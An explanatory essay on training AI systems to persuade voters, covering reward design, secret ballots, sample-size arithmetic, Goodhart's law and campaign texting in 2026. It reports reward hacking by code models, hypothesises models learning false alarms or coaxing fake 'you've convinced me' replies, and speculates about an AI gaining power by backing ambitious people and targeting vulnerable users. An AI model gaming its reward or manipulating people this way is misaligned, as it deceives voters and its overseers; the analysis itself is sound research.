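# Training AI systems on how people vote or are persuaded, and why reliable outcome data are hard to obtain

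## What a training signal needs from a vote or a changed mind

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use it to make their models better at mathematics and programming, where it works well because a computer can check whether an answer is right.

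A political campaign or an advertiser might want to train a model in the same way to win votes or change minds. They would also need a score, but theirs would be much harder to get because ballots are secret, elections are rare, and nobody can see how a voter would have voted without the message. Researchers disagree about how much this shortage of data limits AI influence, and much of the disagreement is about what training needs from its score.

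### How a reward trains a model

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. The learner has to find the right action by trying things, without being shown it. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and a large penalty for running its battery flat. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for a draw.

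For a language model, the action is usually a whole response. Given an algebra problem, for example, the model might write eight solutions, three of which reach the right answer. Those three earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0. Training then makes text like the three more likely and text like the five less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that before training starts, many developers therefore keep only the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

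In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model, π₀. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The formula allows r to come from any source, such as a mark for algebra or a vote.

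In mathematics and code, a simple program can compute r. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which run the code on an input and check the output. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, facts that a database can confirm, and games that end in a win or a loss. These domains suit training because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but can be checked at a glance.

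Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no such check. No program can compute whether a letter of apology is good, for example. Developers instead show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how people would judge a new response. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. The chatbot then trains against the reward model's scores, so no person has to judge each response. The reward is now a prediction of human approval, which can be wrong.

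### What makes a signal useful

A training signal is any information that shows a learning system which of its outputs were better. A useful signal is frequent, prompt, attributable to one output, accurate, and hard to raise without achieving the goal.

Frequency matters because each comparison changes the model only a little. Lambert reports that training on verifiable rewards can repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. This is practical because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, a checking program returns its score instantly and at almost no cost. Promptness matters because the model can't improve its writing until it has received a score and been updated. Elections resemble verifiable domains such as games in that they end in a win or a loss, but they happen far less often. A computer can play a million games of chess in a few hours, while a ballot measure might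 come up once in a decade.

When a reward arrives late, the learner also has to work out what earned it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* calls this the credit assignment problem and illustrates it with a dog whose owner comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to work out which of the day's many actions caused the scolding. A campaign that sends forty messages over two months and then loses has much the same difficulty. This problem doesn't arise in algebra, where each response gets its own score and no outside event affects whether the answer is right.

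*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a reward need not be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that raising it improves performance on the real task. Even in mathematics, a checker can mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote it in an unexpected format. Developers add software that recognises equivalent expressions, and random errors like this mostly just slow training.

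Errors that the model can exploit are more serious. Flattery can raise the score from a reward model but not from a program that runs tests, though tests can still miss cases. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write a kernel, a low-level routine for graphics chips. Some called a ready-made library function instead, and their reward went up because the code passed its tests.

### Four outcomes for one campaign

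Suppose a city holds a vote on a small property-tax rise to keep its libraries open. The Yes campaign uses an AI system to write messages to individual voters and wants the system to improve with use. Whether extra Yes votes are the right thing to reward is a separate question. The campaign first needs something it can count, and it has four options.

The campaign cares about both vote choice and turnout, since a message might win over an opponent or get a supporter to the polls. A record of each person's ballot would serve as ground truth, against which the campaign could check every other measure. But the vote comes once, weeks after most of the messages, and the campaign never sees how any one person voted.

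A stated opinion is easier to get, because the campaign can ask people how they feel about the tax before and after they read a message and have their answers within minutes. But some people may adjust their answers to please the person asking, or change their minds again before election day.

Observable actions, such as giving ten dollars to the campaign or asking for a yard sign, are harder to fake than an opinion because they take money or effort. But they are less common, and a donation may come from someone who was already going to vote Yes.

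Clicks and thumbs-up ratings are the most plentiful signals, and a campaign can count them immediately. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point to click-through rates, user sentiment and agreement in conversation as feedback that developers could use to optimise persuasive models quickly. But a click is weak evidence of persuasion, because people who strongly oppose the campaign's position can click on the link too.

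A campaign can have a lot of data about things only loosely connected to the vote, or very little data about the vote itself.

### The vote that never happens

Even if a city abolished the secret ballot and gave a campaign a complete list of how each person voted, the campaign would still not know which votes its messages had changed.

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they would not otherwise have done, believed or felt. Most of the difficulty is in the word "otherwise". For one voter, the effect of a message is

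effect = vote with the message − vote without the message

counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Only one of those two votes ever takes place. The other is the counterfactual: what would have happened had things gone differently. No improvement in data collection can recover it, because there is no event to record.

The table below describes eight invented voters, all of whom turn out. It shows how each person would vote with and without the message, although no real campaign could see both. The last two columns show which four people are randomly chosen to receive the message and how all eight then vote.

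| Voter | Vote with message | Vote without message | Effect | Gets the message? | Vote that takes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | 0 | no | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | +1 | yes | Yes |
| Carla | No | No | 0 | yes | No |
| Dev | Yes | No | +1 | no | No |
| Elin | Yes | Yes | 0 | yes | Yes |
| Femi | No | Yes | −1 | yes | No |
| Gus | No | No | 0 | no | No |
| Hana | Yes | No | +1 | no | No |

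Five of the eight would vote Yes if everybody received the message, compared with three if nobody did. The message moves Ben, Dev and Hana to Yes and Femi away from Yes, so its average effect is +2/8, or 25 percentage points.

The votes actually cast don't show whether the message changed them. Ben and Elin both received the message and voted Yes, so their records look the same, although the message changed Ben's vote and made no difference to Elin's. Carla's and Femi's records also look the same, although Carla was never going to vote Yes and Femi would have if the campaign had left her alone. A training process that gave a reward of 1 for every Yes would reward the message to Elin as much as the message to Ben, and it could not penalize the message that lost Femi's vote.

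The campaign can still estimate the average effect. Two of the four people who received the message voted Yes, compared with one of the four who did not, a difference of 25 percentage points. This average difference in outcome between people who randomly received a message and people who did not is called the persuasion effect. The estimate is exactly right here by luck. If the draw had picked Ana, Ben, Dev and Hana, the same calculation would have given 50 points. But the estimates average exactly 25 points across all 70 ways of choosing four voters from eight, and in large groups a single estimate is usually close to the true average.

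This only works if the draw is random. Suppose the campaign instead wrote to its existing online followers, Ana, Elin, Femi and Gus. Two of them would vote Yes, and none of the other four people would. The message would appear to have raised the Yes vote by 50 percentage points, when in fact it had gained no votes and lost Femi's. For this reason Gausen, whose team at the AI Security Institute studies how AI systems influence people, regards randomised trials as the gold standard.

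Unlike the answer to an equation, a message's persuasiveness also depends on who reads it. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as inherently subjective and dependent on context, including what the listener already believed. Even a well-measured average therefore describes a particular audience at a particular time, and a message that gained 25 points among these eight people might gain nothing in another city.

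Learning from votes is still possible in principle, because training requires only knowing which of two messages did better, not how either one affected Elin. If the campaign assigns voters at random to message A or message B, people like Elin, who would vote Yes anyway, will land in both groups in roughly equal numbers and cancel out. But the campaign needs a lot of voters. Suppose opinion is evenly split and A is one point better than B. With 1,000 voters in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference by more than two points, enough to hide A's advantage. Reducing that variation to half a point takes about 20,000 voters in each group, or 40,000 people to compare two messages.

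Training can use noisier comparisons than a scientist would accept, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel over many rounds. But a campaign that compared dozens of messages in one election would have completed only one round, and it would have to wait for another vote to find out whether the next batch was any better.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks are more plentiful than votes, so a campaign could train its model on them as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. The danger is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Lambert quotes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among messages that ordinary campaigners write, clicks and votes may well rise together, because an interesting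 message attracts both. But a model trained for clicks will also find messages that attract them in other ways, such as a false alarm that the library closes tomorrow, and clicks will keep rising while votes stall or fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its practice examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model does get better at what the campaign measures, but that differs from what the campaign wants. Sutton and Barto warn of the same problem in chess, where a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and lose the game. The β penalty from the training formula offers some protection, since it keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because their rewards had become less prone to this failure, but a campaign training on clicks would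 have good reason to keep it.

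## Three views on whether AI can be trained to influence people

People who agree that votes make a poor training signal still disagree about whether this will stop AI systems from becoming very persuasive. Some think it will, because an AI system needs to practise on real people, which is expensive. Others think developers can get all the feedback they need from short conversations. Still others think a shortage of feedback from real people hardly matters, because a capable model could practise on simulated people or persuade well without practising.

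### The signal is scarce

The argument that outcome data are scarce starts with how language models learn about people. They train on an enormous amount of human writing, and many then train against a reward model that predicts human approval. Neither stage involves trying to change somebody's mind and finding out whether it worked. A model trained on thousands of arguments about local taxes might predict quite well what a retired homeowner thinks of a library tax measure. Choosing what to say to win that homeowner's vote is a different skill, because it depends on how the homeowner would react to each thing the model might say.

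A developer could give a model this practice by paying large numbers of people to talk to it, or look for a substitute, such as having AI systems persuade one another. Those who think the signal is scarce guess that paying people would cost too much and that no substitute will be good enough, so they expect even very advanced systems to have poor social skills. They give no cost estimate and accept that they could be wrong in two ways. Social skill might come with general intelligence, or a model without much social skill might persuade people by knowing more than they do.

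Evolution is another reason to expect persuasion to be harder for machines than mathematics. For as long as people have lived in groups, they have benefited from being able to persuade others and avoid being fooled. Proving theorems probably helped our ancestors very little. Human persuaders may therefore be much closer to the best possible performance than human mathematicians are.

Practice would also help little if there were not much to learn. No AI can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, because a child can soon learn to play it perfectly, while chess players keep improving for decades. Some sceptics think the limit on persuasive skill is fairly low too. They point out that famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, perhaps because they were the right person at the right time. They also argue that hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work, and that beyond a modest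 level of skill, salespeople succeed by finding the right customers and making many attempts. The fields in which a few experts far outperform everyone else tend to have clear rules and little luck, unlike politics.

Politicians' careers are weak evidence for the low-ceiling argument, because someone who fights five elections in a lifetime has too few results to separate talent from luck. Skill can also matter where luck plays a large part, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but come out ahead over thousands. Critics of the argument add that some people are plainly far more charismatic than others, and cite Lyndon Johnson as an extraordinary political talent. If persuasion is noisy but learnable, a model would need more data to master it, and those data are scarce.

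In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think chance affects these attempts so much that skilled people already do nearly as well as possible.

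Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise how researchers measure persuasion. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, some participants talked to an AI and then simply said whether they believed a claim. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests do not necessarily show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, though they acknowledge that the researchers were open about this limit.

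The same criticism applies to training. If the Yes campaign rewards its model whenever somebody says they agree, the model is trained to win agreement from people who give up nothing by agreeing. That may not prepare it well to persuade homeowners to vote for a tax they will have to pay. But a campaign also does plenty of persuading that isn't against anyone's interests, such as reminding supporters to vote, and an AI could excel at this without proving the prediction wrong.

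*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the prediction baseless and argues that events are already falsifying it. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personalised arguments, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also lists suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. The debates are a weak test because people lose nothing by changing their opinion in one. In the other cases people acted against their own interests, but nobody knows what they would have done without the chatbot, and the cases include no trained human persuader for comparison. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against the claim about trained humans, but the claim about self-interest remains open.

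In 2025, the newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, tried a harder test. The writer opened a market that would end in Yes if other users could persuade the writer to declare it Yes, and promised to try very hard to declare it No. The idea came from a proposal for testing AI, but the writer used people to get a human benchmark. A couple of hundred traders took part. The writer held out against play-money bribes, cat pictures and one user's threat to cut off his own toes, but gave in at the end of the month, after traders had pledged about $4,000 to charity. When the market began, the writer had put the chance of giving in at 20%.

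The author concluded that persuasion provokes resistance, with one side pushing harder for No as the other pushed harder for Yes. The author also came to doubt that benchmarks can measure what people fear about AI persuasion. In most of them, survey participants rate a piece of text, whereas the fear is that AI could get people to do something they had firmly decided not to do. Developers would also soon learn to score well on any strict benchmark without making their models more persuasive, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

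Commenters objected that another person might have held out, and that money was the main reason this one agreed. They also pointed out that pressure does not always provoke resistance. When a group urges someone to drink, for example, each new voice encourages others to join in. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how persuadable people are in general. It better illustrates why practice on people takes so much effort. A month of work and hundreds of comments produced a single Yes, and nobody can be sure which comments led to it.

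### The signal is plentiful

AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion suits machine learning very well because each attempt takes minutes or hours and feedback on many attempts is easy to collect. Even if the reward depended on what listeners thought several days later, she argues, training a system to persuade would be much easier than training one to act in the world over days to years. She adds that a model could start by imitating people who are good at persuasion.

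She suggests two ways to get the feedback. Advertisers can show different versions of an ad to different people and compare the results, or a developer can pay people to chat with a model and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Digital advertisers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so some could afford that.

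Whether 30 million chats are enough depends on what the developer wants to know. If each comparison of two messages took 40,000 people, as it did for the library campaign, 30 million chats would allow only 750 comparisons. But training can use noisier comparisons, and a developer could learn more from each chat by asking for opinions both before and after it. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop a large company that is willing to use opinions as the training reward.

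Companies that run chatbots might not have to pay anyone for data on persuasion, because their users already discuss politics with the chatbots. Some users begin by saying they are open to changing their minds, and a few end by saying the chatbot has convinced them. A company could count how often this happens, or how many messages it takes. But people who say they are open to persuasion are probably easier to persuade than most, and some users may say "you've convinced me" just to end an argument politely. Assigning users to different models at random would spread both groups evenly between the models, but a model could still learn to get users to say they've been convinced when they haven't.

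Barnes also worries that companies could accidentally build persuaders. If they train models on simple customer feedback, she expects the models to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Any listener can report whether an explanation was convincing, but checking whether it was correct may take an expert, so a company trying to reward good explanations can easily end up rewarding convincing ones instead.

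A campaign needs to change voters' minds, however, and a chatbot that told everyone what they wanted to hear would leave their votes as they were. Training on customer feedback might still help a persuader indirectly, by producing an assistant that people like and trust, and whose advice they later follow on subjects they know little about.

Barnes also has doubts about using people's opinions as a reward. The opinions people state immediately after a conversation may not last or reflect what they really believe. Evidence of lasting changes that affect behaviour is harder to collect, although she thinks companies could run follow-up surveys or track how people use their products over time. She also notes that existing persuasion seems to achieve little. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. In the studies of propaganda she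 looked at, measurable effects were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, though most of the people studied had seen very little propaganda.

She attributes this to how little time persuaders usually get with each person. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than canvassers do, because they have years to do it. An AI companion or assistant that someone talks to every day could have a similar influence without being unusually good at arguing.

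Even so, Barnes did not think extreme persuasion was likely to come early. She imagined an AI that had about an even chance of getting a person to trust it above other sources of information, even after a warning that it might be lying. She gave a 15% chance that around $100 million of dedicated effort could produce one at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave 30% each for a companion about as influential as an opinionated partner and an assistant whose advice people trusted over their friends'. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

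### The shortage does not matter much

A model could practise persuasion on simulated voters, since experiments on real ones may be expensive. If one language model can imitate a particular kind of listener closely enough, another can try hundreds of arguments on it and keep those that work. A developer could repeat this for many kinds of listener to learn which arguments work on each.

A simulated audience would even get around the problem that the real Ben votes either with the message or without it, because a computer can run a simulated Ben both ways and compare the results. This is only useful if the simulated Ben reacts to messages as the real one would. A language model may have learned from its training text what people like Ben tend to think without learning what would change their minds. The model being trained may also find quirks in the simulation, such as a phrase that always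 persuades the simulated Ben but has no effect on the real one.

Some persuasion would be hard to simulate in text. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, has persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave by befriending them, and his arguments may have mattered less than the friendships. Who is speaking can matter as much as the words. A model that learns to persuade simulated listeners through text gets no practice using a face, a reputation or a long relationship.

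General ability might be enough to make a model persuasive without practice on real or simulated people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over expert persuaders to how rapidly it delivered information. A model that writes quickly and was trained on a wide range of text has this advantage before it talks to any voters. Feedback from people may still have played a part, because developers commonly train chatbots on human approval, which may also have taught them to be clear and likeable.

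Another argument is that AI would not have to be much more persuasive than a capable human to gain great influence. Lenin and Napoleon took power with human abilities. An AI system could support several ambitious people at once, then concentrate on whoever was making progress. Most people who want that kind of power never get it, but an AI could keep trying after many failures. It could also look for people who are easy to influence. Some chatbot users have already become convinced that they are historically important and badly damaged their lives as a result.

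Sceptics reply that people notice a new form of manipulation and become wary of it, whereas a software flaw works for every attacker until somebody fixes it. Rival politicians could also respond with AI systems of their own. The people most affected by chatbots so far may be unusually vulnerable, in which case they reveal little about how a typical voter would respond.

However, the sceptics' point about salespeople weakens their case. If selling depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts, a system that can hold millions of conversations at once has a large advantage even with average skill. It would mainly need to predict who is receptive, and language models are trained mostly to predict. Finding a few thousand receptive voters could be enough to win a close election, though in a lopsided one a campaign would have to change the minds of people who are not receptive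 at all.

### The facts in dispute

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by answering four questions. One is whether a training process can use ballots at all. If a campaign could turn election results into even a rough score for its messages, it could train on the outcome it cares about, and the argument that outcome data are scarce would be much weaker. Otherwise, developers will have to rely on substitutes such as stated opinions.

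If stated opinions don't predict what people do, a model trained on the 30 million chats in Barnes's estimate would learn to change survey answers and little else. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but it found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information changed attitudes but showed no sign of driving the actions, which is some evidence against the view that facts alone win votes. Petition signatures and donations are easy to count, however, so a developer could reward a model for producing them directly.

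Researchers cannot tell from a rising score during training whether gains on recorded or simulated responses carry over to real people. To find out, they would have to randomly assign people to talk to the model from either before or after training, and see which version changes more minds.

Such training may also affect a model's accuracy. A model rewarded for changing minds is rewarded for telling the truth only when the truth is more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models, some with extra training for persuasion, on 76,977 people and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. A campaign would have its own reason to check a model's claims, because it may lose votes won with an invented budget figure when a local newspaper looks the figure up.

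## What ballots can and cannot tell a training process

A campaign that tried to train an AI system on votes would face several obstacles. People vote in secret, elections are rare, and officials publish results by area instead of by person. The vote often comes weeks after a message, rival campaigns send their own messages, and most messages have little effect. Money and careful design can overcome some of these obstacles, but secrecy is harder to overcome because governments introduced it on purpose.

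### Why nobody can look up a vote

In the early 19th century, British voters announced their choices aloud. Americans often handed in party-printed ballots, sometimes on coloured paper that anyone nearby could recognise. A landlord could evict tenants who voted against his wishes, and anyone who bought a vote could check that the seller had voted as agreed. Australian colonies began using government-printed ballots, marked in private, in the 1850s. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, and most American states had followed by the end of the century.

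The secret ballot protects people from bribery and coercion because they can't prove how they voted. Paying for a vote makes little sense if the seller can take the money and vote the other way. But training an AI system by rewarding messages that win votes requires data on how particular people voted, which is the same information a briber needs. The shortage of data is therefore partly deliberate. Only a change in the law, not an advance in AI, could end it, and that change would make votes easier to buy.

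American campaigns can find out who voted. Nearly every state keeps a list of registered voters, known as the voter file, which shows the elections each person voted in but not whom they voted for. Many states also list party registration. This helps a campaign guess how someone will vote, but a person who changes their mind shortly before the election is unlikely to change their registration. Some counties publish an anonymous record of every ballot, but without names a campaign can't match the ballots to the people who received its messages.

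Turnout is therefore the one part of voting that a campaign can observe person by person. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports an experiment on 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms. Some of the voters received information about how both parties oversee the counting of votes. The information raised trust in the election by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote. A training process that rewarded gains in trust would have favoured this message even though it lowered turnout.

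Turnout would be a useful reward for a campaign that already knows who its supporters are, but it can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. In the library campaign, a message that gets Ana to the polls and one that gets Carla there would receive the same reward, although Ana votes Yes and Carla votes No.

### How many voters a comparison takes

Suppose that ballots were public after all. The campaign would still need a lot of them. The standard formula for the number of voters needed in each group is

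n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who vote Yes and d is the difference the campaign wants to detect. If a message did nothing, the 1.96 limits the campaign's chance of wrongly finding an effect to 5%. The 0.84 gives the campaign an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

If opinion is evenly split, p is 0.5, and for a one-point effect, d is 0.01. The formula then gives 39,200 voters per group. Groups of 20,000 would reduce chance variation to half a point, but the campaign would still miss a real one-point effect about half the time.

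Training usually needs finer comparisons than this. A language model can already write a decent message about library funding, so it improves by learning which of two decent messages is slightly better. If they differ by 0.2 points, d is five times smaller. The formula squares d, so the campaign needs 25 times as many voters, or 980,000 per group. Comparing two messages would therefore take nearly two million people.

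If Cao and Athey's 14,000 voters were split evenly, and about half would have voted anyway, the same formula implies that the experiment could reliably detect only turnout changes of about 2.4 points or more. Researchers can detect smaller changes by using past voting records to predict who will turn out, but an estimate of 1.4 points from a sample of this size is still fairly uncertain.

Training can use noisier comparisons. With 1,000 voters in each group, a message that is truly one point better will win about 67% of the time, which is enough to learn from if there are many such comparisons. But running many small experiments mostly spreads voters over more messages and doesn't greatly reduce the total number needed. If the true difference is 0.2 points, the better message wins only about 54% of these comparisons, so nearly half would train the model toward the worse message.

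A model trained this way would also improve slowly. The United States holds federal elections every two years, so ten rounds of training on them would take about two decades. By then the candidates, the issues and the AI model would all have changed.

### When most people never answer

These figures assume that everyone who is meant to get a message pays attention to it, but most people don't open the door or reply to a text. Suppose a conversation raises support by one point among the people who have it, but only 10% of those on the campaign's list do. The average effect across the whole list is then 0.1 points. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many voters, so the campaign now needs 3.92 million people in each group.

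Leaving out the people who didn't answer could bias the comparison, because those who open the door to a canvasser may be older, for example, or more interested in politics than those who don't. The campaign would have to compare them with people in the other group who would have opened the door, and it doesn't know who those people are because nobody knocked on their doors.

The solution is to knock on everybody's door. Canvassers begin every conversation the same way, and only after a voter has answered, they turn to the campaign's message or, for a placebo group, to an unrelated subject. The campaign can then compare the two groups using only the people who answered. It still needs 39,200 conversations in each group, but at a 10% response rate it can get them by trying to reach 392,000 people per group instead of 3.92 million.

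| Effect to detect | Who is compared | People to contact in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, if everyone engages | everyone | 39,200 |
| 0.2 points between two messages, if everyone engages | everyone | 980,000 |
| 1 point among the 10% who engage | everyone on the list | 3,920,000 |
| 1 point among the 10% who engage | only those who engage, with a placebo group | 392,000 |

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) used placebo groups in their own experiments with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. They could not look up how the people who answered the door had voted, so the organisation surveyed them and offered gift cards to encourage replies. A precinct's official result would not have helped, because it combines the votes of those people with the votes of neighbours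 who didn't answer. A campaign that uses a placebo group can check turnout in the voter file, but it has to rely on what people say about their vote choice because ballots are secret.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used AI systems to text voters in 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the systems answer voters who reply, usually by drawing on speeches, press releases and other approved material from the campaign. Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, told CBS that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations. That is roughly one conversation for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had a slightly higher response rate, with about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts.

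Vector gave higher reply rates in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5–10% of people responded and 10–20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. These rates are compatible with the lower figures if Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

If ballots were public and Vector had sent each of its 3 million texts to a different person, with a persuasive message for half and a neutral one for the other half, it could detect an average difference of about 0.16 percentage points between the two groups. But if the texts affected only people who went on to have conversations, those conversations would have to move them by about 14 points to produce that average. The test would be much more sensitive if it compared only people who had conversations, using those who had neutral ones as a placebo group. With 17,500 conversations of each kind, Vector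 could detect an effect of about 1.5 points.

Even then, 35,000 conversations are fewer than half of the 78,400 needed to detect a one-point effect. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between two persuasive approaches would take 1.96 million conversations and, at Vector's rate, about 168 million texts.

The actual situation is worse than this, because one person can receive several texts. If Vector texted each person three times, it reached only a million people. Its conversations were also spread across clients, so a message about one candidate's record may have had no equivalent in another race.

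Texting makes experiments easier to run. Software can send every voter the same opening line and then choose at random how to continue with those who reply. To compare two persuasive approaches, the firm wouldn't need a placebo group, since everyone in the comparison would have replied to the same text. It couldn't compare opening lines this way, because different openings might attract replies from different kinds of people. After the election, the firm could check the voter file to see which of the people who replied had voted.

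In the meantime, campaigns get a guess about each voter. Convos, which supplies texting systems, scores each person who has a conversation on a scale from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for an enthusiastic supporter who might volunteer. The score helps a campaign decide whom to call, but it is an estimate that software makes from what the person typed. Training a model to raise it would reward conversations that the software scores highly, whether or not they won votes.

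As of late November 2026, no published trial of AI canvassing in the 2026 midterms appears to have measured turnout or used official results. Firms may have run private tests, since Vector told NPR that candidates don't want to give away their "secret sauce". In an earlier experiment that came closer to testing a chatbot's effect on votes, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. People who used the chatbot answered detailed questions better, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. The chatbot was designed to inform, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots designed to persuade.

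Political strategists have already drawn conclusions from who won in 2026. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on such ads, over 90% of it to support Republicans, many of whom lost. A Democratic strategist thought that the ads weren't pivotal and that many were too absurd to work. The losses don't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the ads. Using wins and losses as a training reward would repeat the mistake of judging ads by who won.

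Response rates could also change as people get used to AI texts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than outreach by a human, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. But they were not consistently less willing to take part, so it isn't clear that AI would get fewer replies. If it did, a campaign that has to compare everyone on its list could need many more people, because halving the response rate quadruples the number required.

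### Small effects that fade

A one-point effect may be unrealistically large for an American general election. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, they raised support for their candidate by an average of 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that they persuaded about one voter in 800. A campaign would need about 2.3 million voters per group just to detect an effect that small, without comparing messages.

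Many of these experiments relied on surveys, but experiments that randomly assigned whole precincts and used official returns found an average effect of −0.02 points, so unreliable survey answers don't explain the result. The campaigners also seem to have been competent. Working America's canvassers had no measurable effect on vote choice in the randomised experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, but the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and its canvassing raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016.

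Kalla and Broockman think the difference comes from what voters already know. In a general election, most people can follow the party label, and by the last few weeks they have heard the arguments that matter to them. In a primary or a vote on a ballot measure, voters have no party label to guide them, so a message can influence them more. The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures and 4.5 points for primaries, but the primary studies varied so much that the confidence interval for their average included zero.

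A rival campaign can't cancel a message's effect in an experiment by replying only to the people who received it, because it doesn't know who was assigned to which group. It can still affect the result by changing what everyone has heard before the message arrives. A message might therefore do well because the other side ran a weak campaign that year, and a model trained on that success could fail against a stronger opponent.

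The score also depends on when the campaign measures it. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, Working America's canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points shortly afterwards. The effect was gone when the organisation surveyed the same voters again around election day, and its canvassing later in the campaign had no detectable effect. Mailers in state legislative races followed a similar pattern in Doherty and Adler's experiment, which Kalla and Broockman reanalysed. Mailers sent months ahead produced a three-point gain that disappeared before the election, and the same mailers had no clear effect when sent close to the vote.

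A campaign that trains its model on results measured before the election would therefore reward the model for gains that won't last until people vote. If the campaign waits for the election, it gets a more relevant score, but the effect it is measuring may be close to zero.

None of these experiments tested an AI system, and Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages. If AI did have large effects, the shortage of data would also matter less. If two ways of conducting a conversation differed by three points among the people who had one, detecting the difference would take about 4,400 conversations per group. Vector's 35,000 conversations would be enough for about four such comparisons if ballots were public. The number of voters needed is enormous mainly because the effects are small, so it is a stronger reason to doubt that a campaign could use ballots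 to make small improvements to its messages than to doubt that it could discover a much better approach.

### What precinct results can recover

Officials publish how many people in each precinct voted for each side. A campaign can use these totals to measure a message's effect if it randomly chooses which precincts receive the message. Randomly choosing voters within a precinct wouldn't work, because the total would combine the votes of those who received the message and those who didn't.

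The economists Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi (2015), in *How Do Voters Respond to Information?*, tested messages in the re-election campaign of the mayor of Arezzo, an Italian city with 77,386 eligible voters. They randomly divided its 95 precincts into four groups, which received messages about the mayor's competence, messages about his left-leaning values, both, or neither. The competence message cited an urban development plan that the regional government had ranked first, and the values message mentioned public services such as childcare centres.

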